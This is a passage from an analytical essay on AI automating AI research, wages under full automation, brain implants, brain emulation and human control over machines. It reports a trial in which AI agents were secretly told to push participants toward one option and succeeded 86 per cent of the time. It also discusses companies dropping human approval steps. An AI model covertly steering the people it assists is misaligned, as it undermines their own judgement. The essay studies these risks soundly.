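Anthropic thinks research could accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose questions well. If setting directions is 5 per cent of a researcher's work and machines take over the rest, she could direct twenty times as many projects, given enough chips. But her twentieth idea would probably be worse than her first, and Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue. They need more help choosing between ideas than producing them, so skill in choosing is valuable for now and an obvious target for automation.

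OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Even then, the company could let the system choose the experiments and have people decide their purpose.

Giving permission is different, because better judgment doesn't automatically bring the right to decide. A machine might predict the dangers of a new model more accurately than any executive, but it can approve the model's release only if the company lets it. Anthropic's index doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as whether to deploy a model, since people still approve the output at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues infer such a shift from the index in their summary, but later in the report they acknowledge that the most consequential decisions remain with senior staff. They also find that Anthropic is considering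 reserving certain decisions for people as AI takes on more of the work, but hasn't specified which.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the number of chips used for models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase in chips used for those made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. People therefore had considerable control over which model the company worked on, but the restriction hardly reduced total computing in the kinds of training that OpenAI analysed.

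Someone can have this authority without contributing any judgement of her own. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people made choices with the help of AI agents, each secretly instructed to favour a particular option. The participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They could refuse, so they kept their formal authority, but the agents strongly influenced how they used it.

### What researchers expected

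For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI tools would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of projects while people still set the overall direction, and finally run whole cycles of research by themselves. Anthropic's index fits the middle stage fairly well.

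One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at the last stage, and said that companies would then "try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies already have an incentive to do so. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting a session would take about a fifth as long. The saving would be smaller for a researcher who runs several sessions at once and answers each in turn, but she would still be the slowest part of the process. Once a machine can fix failures or judge results as well as she can, a company loses nothing by replacing her for those tasks, but if it also stops waiting for her permission, it gives up a chance to stop the work.

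The interviews are a better guide to how researchers think than to how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and about one in seven agreed to take part. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe their work will change the world.

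The researchers also disagreed about who would get to use AI systems capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems to themselves and four expected companies to release them. Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competition and the shortage of chips. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using its best system than by renting it out. Others said that companies have to show investors growing revenue, so they need to sell what they build. If companies kept their best systems to themselves, only a few thousand employees would be able to use them to develop the next generation, and a university researcher with a better idea couldn't test it on those systems.

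## The value of human work when machines can do all of it

If an AI system can do everything a researcher does at a lower cost, a company that cares only about the research has no reason to keep paying the researcher her old salary. The same could eventually be true of every job, including physical ones if robots become good enough. The researcher could still find paid work, because a person can be worth hiring even when a machine is better at everything.

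### Comparative advantage

The usual argument that human work would still have value when machines can do all of it is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose a machine and a gardener can both weed flower beds and draw garden plans.

| | Beds weeded in an hour | Plans drawn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 100 |
| Gardener | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it could draw ten plans in the time it takes to weed one bed, while the gardener could draw only one in the time she takes. If she weeds ten beds, she frees an hour of machine time, which produces 100 plans. She could have drawn only ten plans herself while weeding. The machine's owner can therefore give her any number of plans between 10 and 100 for the ten beds, and both of them gain.

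This guarantees that a profitable trade exists, but not any particular wage. If an hour of machine time costs $1, the owner can have a bed weeded for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the gardener more than 10 cents an hour. If scarce compute raises the price of a machine hour to $100, the limit is $10. In general, the most she can earn per hour at a task is the price of a machine hour divided by the number of hours she would need to do the same work.

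Whether she earns 10 cents or $10 an hour, she can buy the same amount of anything that machines make unaided, because an hour of weeding pays for six minutes of machine time, enough for ten plans. The wage matters more for housing, because machines don't make land. To rent a room for $20 a day, she would have to work two hours at the higher wage and 200 hours at the lower one.

Better machines make her poorer when they improve faster at her best task than at everything else. If the machine became twice as fast only at weeding, an hour of her weeding would save only three minutes of machine time, enough to produce five plans instead of ten. If it also became twice as fast at making plans, those three minutes would still produce ten, and she would be no poorer.

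Hiring people also takes up machine time. When that time costs $1 an hour, an hour of the gardener's work is worth six minutes of it. If the machine needs longer than that to explain the job and check the result, employing her loses money even if she works for free. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* mentions a common comparison of people after AGI to ants. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every task people can. Some argue that such an AI would still benefit from trading with people, since its own time would have other uses. But people don't trade with ants, partly because nobody can explain a job to an ant. People can follow instructions, but instructing them might be slow for a much faster machine.

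### Wages set by the price of compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to a whole economy under these conditions. He assumes that machines can do all valuable work, including physical work, if they have enough compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

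He divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing food and energy, doing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay the same size while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases, and he suspects academic economics is supplementary too.

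In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo argues that machines will not leave any of this work entirely to people, because the amount of human labour is fixed while compute keeps growing. If only people grew food, the food supply would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, and it would become worthwhile to move some machines into farming. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which might seem to imply that machines should leave some tasks entirely to people. In Ricardo's theory, a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and set their relative price.

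In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The important feature is the plus sign. In most models of today's economy, extra machines make each worker more valuable. Here, a worker adds A times the compute needed to replace her, however many other computers exist, and that is her wage. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). If Q and H are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900, output rises fiftyfold and total wages don't change, so workers receive 1 per cent.

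People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this limit, because employers would replace them with compute if it were cheaper. Restrepo therefore thinks such work could give people stable and familiar jobs but not rising wages.

How soon labour's share would fall depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo uses estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴, which would reduce labour's share to practically zero. He puts their present capacity at 10²¹. On the lower estimate for a brain, that equals 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people, and capacity would have to grow about 700,000-fold before labour's share fell to 10 per cent. Capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007. At that rate, the fall would take more than thirty years.

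The brain may be a poor guide to how much compute machines need to replace people, though. The earlier estimate that OpenAI's capacity could amount to some 20 million AI researchers implies that machines could do so with far less than the brain comparison suggests. If so, the fall would come sooner.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than they did before it. A small group of them could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the market paid them less than that, total output would rise when they left, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently. Some workers could still lose, as long as others gained more. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Real workers also use land, buildings and machinery, and a group that withdrew would have to outbid the AI economy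 for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone, although the combined income from wages and those other inputs would still rise, which doesn't help workers who have only their labour to sell.

### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a gloomier conclusion about wages because the workers in their model start out with capital to work with. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine would need to perform them, and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time. Machines eventually do all human tasks if those tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

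Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in more machinery counters this downward pressure by making labour scarce again. Wages tend to rise in the early stages of automation and fall in the later ones, unless investment keeps pace with automation.

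Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If machines suddenly became able to do 90 per cent of tasks, covering those tasks evenly would take nine units. Since the economy wouldn't have enough machines, about 44 per cent of workers would do tasks that machines could also do, and would earn only what a machine earns. The remaining workers couldn't get more, because the others could take their jobs. With that much capital, wages reach this floor once machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks. In the simulations, the floor is about 36 per cent of the starting wage.

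| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

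In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay at the floor. A long tail of human tasks protects wages only if machines take it over slowly enough. With the same parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18 per cent a year, wages eventually fall to the floor, even though machines never take over every task.

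Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also speed up research, the wage floor rises, so workers could become richer even as their share of income shrinks. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, that limit eventually constrains investment and wages fall to what a machine earns, even if some tasks remain for people. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two additions in one model, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

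Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a similar reversal in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers raise wages at first because they mostly get better at jobs they already do, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later they take over so many jobs that wages fall as fast as the price of computers, with no lower limit as long as computers keep getting cheaper. Meanwhile, the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before.

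For someone without property, these models seem a better guide than Restrepo's assurance about total wages. Workers today earn part of their wages because the equipment they operate is useless without them, and they would lose that part once the equipment could operate itself.

### When a few tasks remain

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is more hopeful, mainly because he expects people to remain necessary for a long time. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. Jones attributes this partly to bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so he calculates that even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for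 a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another of his illustrative calculations, in which cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, AI replaces all of it, and GDP rises by 19 per cent.

Tasks that are weak links can benefit the people who do them. In a Stanford podcast introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones explains that income goes to whatever is scarce. A phone now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer chip of the 1970s, but its owner still has to decide what to calculate. Less than 5 per cent of US national income goes to computing.

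Jones uses radiology to show how this works within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. The United States now has more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many other things radiologists do besides reading scans. He argues that automating three-quarters of a job can raise its pay, but automating all of it lowers pay, as he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

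Benjamin Jones makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Farm machinery replaced the vast majority of jobs, yet workers prospered because food became so cheap that people could spend their money on other things. He thinks workers could gain again if AI is far better than people at the jobs it takes, because prices would then fall sharply. But farm workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, and his argument assumes some such jobs will remain.

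A simulation shows how much depends on that assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future*, compare three long-run outcomes:

- If some tasks always need people, capital's share of income falls to zero, so nearly everything goes to workers.
- If human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, capital receives about a third.
- If machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero, and income per person becomes infinite in about two centuries.

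Whether workers get almost all of the income or almost none therefore depends on the last few tasks left to automate. Jones's optimism about wages is reasonable if machines never manage those tasks, for the same reason that such tasks could limit the automation of AI research. It does not apply if machines eventually do them all.

### Work that people want from people

Even if machines can do all work, some customers might insist on a person. AEI's *The End of Work* argues that as societies get richer, they spend more on live music, personal trainers and other services with a human touch, and predicts that families will prefer human carers for elderly parents. Jones similarly suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve people.

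Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive strong competition. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive where people mainly want a result, but weaker where the human is part of what they are paying for. People still watch chess grandmasters play, for example, although engines have been far better for many years.

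If customers specifically want a human to do the work, compute can't replace that person, so Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply. Suppose workers now receive 60 units of a total income of 100. If the economy grows a hundredfold and people spend 5 per cent of their income on human work, workers receive 500 units, more than eight times as much as before, even though their share of income has fallen from 60 to 5 per cent. Much of that might go to a small number of stars, since one famous musician can perform for millions. These earnings also depend on customers knowing who did the work, because a robot that people couldn't distinguish from a human carer would compete with human carers.

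A violinist in such an economy would have an income. She would also contribute to the concert, but only because the audience would value it less without a human performer. She would add nothing to the design of new medicines or the next generation of machines. Someone who weaves cloth for pleasure, with no buyers, would have no income and contribute nothing to anyone else's results, though she might be happy.

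Benzell and Fradkin think work of this kind could keep labour's share above zero for centuries. According to Empiricrafting, which publishes their podcast, Benzell sees a more than 90 per cent chance of a large decline in that share after AGI, but a less than 10 per cent chance that it falls to roughly zero within a hundred years. Fradkin doubts that results about the infinite long run are much use for predicting the next century. That is a fair criticism of Restrepo's conclusion about labour's share, but workers would still notice a fall from 60 per cent to 5.

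### Owning the machines

People could also live on income from capital. In the example where compute grows until workers receive 1 per cent of income, the owners of the compute receive the other 99 per cent. If everyone owned an equal share, the average worker would receive 99 times her wage from the compute she owned. A worker who owned none would receive only her wage.

Restrepo suggests either taxing the owners to pay for a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Jones adds that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. The money would clearly be available, but whether people without economic value could make sure they received it is a political question.

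Owning existing chips preserves a person's income but doesn't mean they contribute anything, since a chip does the same calculations whoever owns it. A person who receives an equal share of public compute also benefits without contributing.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Governments could require a person for certain jobs even when machines do them better. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might choose not to replace priests, judges and lawmakers, for example. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

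A law requiring a doctor to sign every prescription would preserve her income, but she would still contribute to patients' care only if she caught more mistakes than she introduced. If she were free to refuse to sign, she would also keep some authority, even if she used it badly. Judges are somewhat different, because people may want a human to answer for a verdict, and a machine can't meet that demand by being more accurate.

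Such rules would cost more over time. In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth gives up little output at first, but eventually almost everything the economy could have produced. Workers would earn higher wages, but society would be far poorer than it could have been. Voters might reasonably ask whether taxing the machines could provide the same income at a lower cost.

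### How replacement would unfold

Even without such laws, employers may take a long time to replace people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might still employ human researchers even if AI could match them at the same cost, because new technology spreads slowly. Until then, people may keep their income, and they may still make a real contribution where machines are not yet doing their tasks.

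Restrepo describes two ways the change could happen. If machines can do the work but compute is scarce, employers automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Total wages rise throughout, though individual workers have periods of falling pay. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, each breakthrough lets machines take over a task immediately. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which vanishes once machines can do the last of those tasks.

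An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips could resemble the gradual case, because machines would learn to do more jobs than the available compute could support. But the same progress might reduce the compute each job needs so much that chips would no longer be scarce.

Jones expects the change to be slow. In many of the simulations he describes in the podcast, growth eventually reaches 30 per cent a year or more, but the acceleration is barely noticeable for about 75 years. The simulations extrapolate from historical rates of automation, so they are a weaker guide if AI departs from those rates. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* include a much faster case, with GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030. In every scenario, employment shifts away from cognitive occupations, where wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster.

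So far, AI has had little visible effect on overall employment. EconoFact's July 2026 discussion *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* reports that researchers comparing jobs, places and people more and less exposed to AI mostly find no meaningful difference in how they fare. Smaller studies, however, find large effects on productivity. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning* warns against drawing strong conclusions from any current finding, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data and AI's abilities are changing quickly.

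A longer series of such data would still not settle what happens under full automation, because today's AI leaves many tasks to people, and in most of these models workers can do well while that is true. Steady or rising wages in 2026 would fit Jones's slow transformation, but wages also rise slightly at first in Korinek and Suh's scenario in which machines can do everything within twenty years.

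## Joining human minds to machines

People who can no longer improve on a machine's work might try to become partly machine. If a machine were part of a researcher, its discoveries would be partly hers, and she might keep contributing however good machines became.

### From symbiosis to merger

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would become as closely coupled as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither species can do without the other. In 1957 he had tried to log his own working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements. A computer that did all this preparation instantly would have made him nearly seven times as fast.

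Licklider described the symbiosis between people and computers as a fairly long interim, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military importance alone before 1980. That left about 5 years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500. During that time people would set the goals, "at least in the early years". He also described a less happy arrangement, in which engineers try to automate a system completely, fall short, and keep human operators for whatever they couldn't automate.

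Vinge called this general approach intelligence amplification, and included networks and human-computer teams as well as links to the brain. He thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, whereas AI researchers would have to work out what minds are before they could build one. This argument has aged badly, because researchers have since built very capable AI systems by training them on what people have written, without understanding how brains work.

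He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but concluded that he couldn't say it was. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. Their brains would still carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Kurzweil wants people to merge physically with machines. In his 2024 book, he expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through blood vessels during the 2030s and connect the brain's outer layer, the cortex, to artificial neurons on remote computers. He expects this to expand human intelligence millions of times over by around 2045. Nobody has built such robots, and the closest existing technology is a surgically inserted brain implant.

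### What implants can do now

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. Most people who have one are paralysed. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, 2024) counted 67 participants in the trials it found. Elon Musk's company Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people were enrolled in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Other companies have implanted devices too, but the world total still seems to be in the hundreds at most.

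The fastest implants for communication decode attempted speech. The patient tries to say a sentence, and software works out the words from activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and tongue. In 2023 one team reached 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Another reached 78 that year, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words and a similar error rate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card et al., 2025) reports that a man with paralysis used his implant at home at about 56 words a minute with up to 99 per cent of the words correct, which is much more accurate than the 2023 implants but no faster.

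Neuralink says its first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second in a test that involved clicking on squares in a grid, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely.) Devices that need no surgery can be far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* gives 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for a headband and about 5 to 6 for a mouse.

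These are very good results for someone who can't otherwise speak or move, but they give a healthy person no reason to have the operation, since she can already talk and use a mouse. For Kurzweil's merger to happen, implants would have to do far more than her mouth and hands can.

### Ten bits a second

The trouble may be that her mouth and hands aren't what slows her down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. They ask how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist produces two words a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit per character, since English is so predictable, that comes to

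2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

People process information at a similarly low rate even when the task involves no movement. In blindfold contests, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One champion needed 5.5 seconds to take in a cube with about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. Record holders memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second and the order of a pack of cards at about 18. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second.

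The table applies the same conversion to speech and typing. The figure for average typists comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 people described in The New York Times (2024).

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant used at home, 2025 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implants in the laboratory, 2023 | 62 and 78 | 5.2 and 6.5 |
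| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

Brain implants now communicate about as fast as the average typist. If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at about 10 bits per second, implants can get only a little faster before the person's own thinking limits them. Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle.

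The number is rough. Their own list includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech figure is higher than the narrator's partly because its calculation corrects less for how predictable language is. But a fourfold or fivefold error would matter little to someone who hopes for a millionfold gain.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that he and Andrew Pruszynski later argued that this control of movement engages most neurons in the central nervous system. The objection matters for a paralysed person who wants to control a robotic body, because the implant might usefully carry much more than 10 bits per second. It matters less for someone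 who wants to contribute to physics, as Sauerbrei told The New York Times that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

A larger gap is that every measurement depends on what people eventually do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that plans or meanings might move through the brain faster than anyone can express them, and says that only experiments can settle how much faster. But he doubts that recording more neurons would let people communicate at that speed. An implant might pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, or one she happened to read. A word counts as something she said only if she selected it and would confirm it, and selecting takes her time even if the electrodes record instantly.

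Paradromics, which makes brain implants, reasons that if the limit on the speed of thought is real, more sensory input is unlikely to make thought faster. The company has reported data rates of more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep that listened to sequences of tones. This is a fair test of the hardware, but it doesn't measure how fast a person could communicate thoughts through an implant.

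Kurzweil could answer that he is proposing to extend the cortex, not just to speed up communication. Some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical cortical neuron carries about 10 bits per second, so together the fibres might carry two billion bits per second, even though the person still talks at the usual rate. An artificial extension of the cortex could in principle exchange information with the brain at a similar rate. The limit of 10 bits per second on behaviour doesn't rule this out, although the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass that limit.

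The engineering is a very long way off. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 of those fibres, and most of what surgeons have achieved so far is reading signals from the brain, rather than writing signals to it. In 1993, Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but that adding a fast link to a brain without giving up any existing pathway would be vastly harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed starting with animals.

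### Waiting for children to grow up

Genetic routes to greater intelligence that work only on embryos can't enhance the adults who invent them. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, predicts a trait from each embryo's DNA and transfers the most promising embryo. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated that near-perfect prediction might increase the gain to about 11.5 points.

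A child born from an embryo selected today is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the mid-2050s. A child conceived in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, would be starting a research career about now. Laboratories might one day grow eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and so fit several rounds of selection into a few years, but the resulting child would still need to grow up and go to school.

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait if it worked. However, many of the genes linked to intelligence seem to act while the brain is developing, and nobody knows how much changing them later would achieve. Biological enhancement could matter a great deal if AI progress stalls for decades, but it can't keep people level with machines whose developers release a new generation every few months.

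### Copying a brain

Brain emulation means mapping a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. The largest complete maps so far are of fruit flies. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord has about 166,000 neurons.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map into a simulation. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. This is impressive for such crude neurons, but the simulated brain doesn't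 learn and has no hormones or hunger.

Researchers can simulate far more neurons if they don't try to copy an individual brain. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They wired it from data on typical mouse brains. A human brain simulated the same way wouldn't reproduce a particular person, so it wouldn't help someone who hopes to survive as an emulation.

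A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The best-known detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre and takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so at the same resolution the images would fill over a trillion gigabytes. Even a perfect wiring map may not be enough. Since 1986, biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they still can't reproduce all of its behaviour. The map doesn't reliably show how strong each connection is, what chemical signals pass around it or how it changes when the worm learns.

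The 10-bit estimate suggests that the file a person needs could be much smaller than a full map of her brain's connections. Zheng and Meister calculate that specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes, but that a person who memorised at record speed, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If so, what she has learned is less than a ten-thousandth of what the wiring could hold. The scan would still have to cover every connection, because nobody knows which ones hold her memories. The estimate of what she has learned might be too low if practised movements take up much more, as Sauerbrei's objection suggests.

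Superintelligent machines might solve all of these problems. People would then have missed the intelligence explosion and could at best catch up with it.

### The biological share

Suppose the engineering works. A researcher's brain and an attached machine start out doing equal amounts of useful thinking, and the machine's output doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After one year the brain does a third of the work, and after ten years it does one part in 1,025. Kurzweil's own forecast implies the same decline, because if a mind grows a millionfold and the brain does not, the brain supplies about a millionth of it. Chalmers accepts the point, and thinks that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

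A tiny share can still be a real contribution, as Lackenby's was to his proof. But if the merged researcher's brain never notices anything that the machine part of her misses, the combined mind would think just as well without the brain, and perhaps faster because it would no longer have to wait for it. Zheng and Meister expect something similar on the roads. Once people no longer drive, engineers can redesign the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people will have to keep off them because they will be too slow.

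One reply is that the human part needn't do any thinking if it supplies the goals. A slow brain could do this, since 10 bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 goals. Musk has compared this arrangement to the present brain, in which the cortex is far more intelligent than the older structures behind hunger and fear, yet much of its work serves them.

This seems to me the best case for a merger, though it proves less than it promises.

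The cortex and the parts of the brain that produce hunger belong to one body, so neither can survive without the other, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. A machine that consults a person only because its designers made it do so would lose nothing if they dropped the requirement. The person could also give the machine its aims without an implant, for example by telephone. An implant that could write to the brain as well as read it might even make things worse, because the machine could then change the aims it was supposed to receive.

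Another reply is that an emulation could improve too. Once a person runs on a computer, faster chips make her think faster, and engineers could enlarge her memory or run several copies of her. She would no longer have a fixed biological part to limit her. But she would be competing with AI systems that designers can change in any way that helps, while changes to her would have to leave enough intact for her to remain herself. She would probably fall behind unless that requirement limited her improvement very little.

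### Whether the same person is left

A person can remain a partner to machines by becoming an emulation only if the emulation is the same person. Chalmers gives an argument on each side. In the argument against, a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming him, and a computer runs the copy. Dave still exists, so the copy seems to be somebody else. Destroying the original brain during the scan wouldn't seem to turn the copy into Dave, so in that case Dave would have died.

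Suppose instead that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. He notices nothing, and it would be strange to say that he died in any particular month. But if he survives each month, he survives all hundred, and by then his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

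The argument is weakest where it moves from surviving each month to surviving all hundred. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves no heap. If survival comes in degrees, a hundred losses too small to notice could add up to a large one. Chalmers also needs the artificial brain to be conscious. He argues that if Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, Dave would go on sincerely describing vivid colours he no longer saw, although nothing had gone wrong in his reasoning. Chalmers finds this hard to believe. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology don't accept this argument.

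Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only replacements that work exactly like the original. After a hundred months Dave is no better at physics than before, so he would still need upgrades to keep up with the machines, and each upgrade would change how he thinks. Speed alone would also change him. If he was 40 when he uploaded and then ran a thousand times as fast, his biological life would make up only 4 per cent of his memories after one calendar year. Vinge thought a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and Dave would live through that many years within a decade. To avoid this, his mind would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the one it started from.

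Growth doesn't always end a person, since most people consider adults the same people as the infants they once were, despite enormous differences. An upgraded Dave who remembered his old life and cared about the same things might have as good a claim to be the same person. If so, at least one human would have stayed a partner. His neighbours who declined the operation would still be stay-behinds, dependent on his goodwill.

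## Whether people could still decide

Dave's neighbours would depend on his goodwill only if nobody could overrule him. Shareholders direct engineers whose work they couldn't do, so people who fall behind the machines might still decide what the machines work on. The case against this has three premises:

1. Machines will act faster than people can review their actions.
2. Machines will produce work that people can't check.
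3. Companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't.

If all three premises are true, people will hand over decisions or approve them without knowing what they are approving. Speed and difficulty alone wouldn't force this, because people could make the machines wait until somebody had checked their work. Competition is the reason to think they won't, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

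### Too fast to stop

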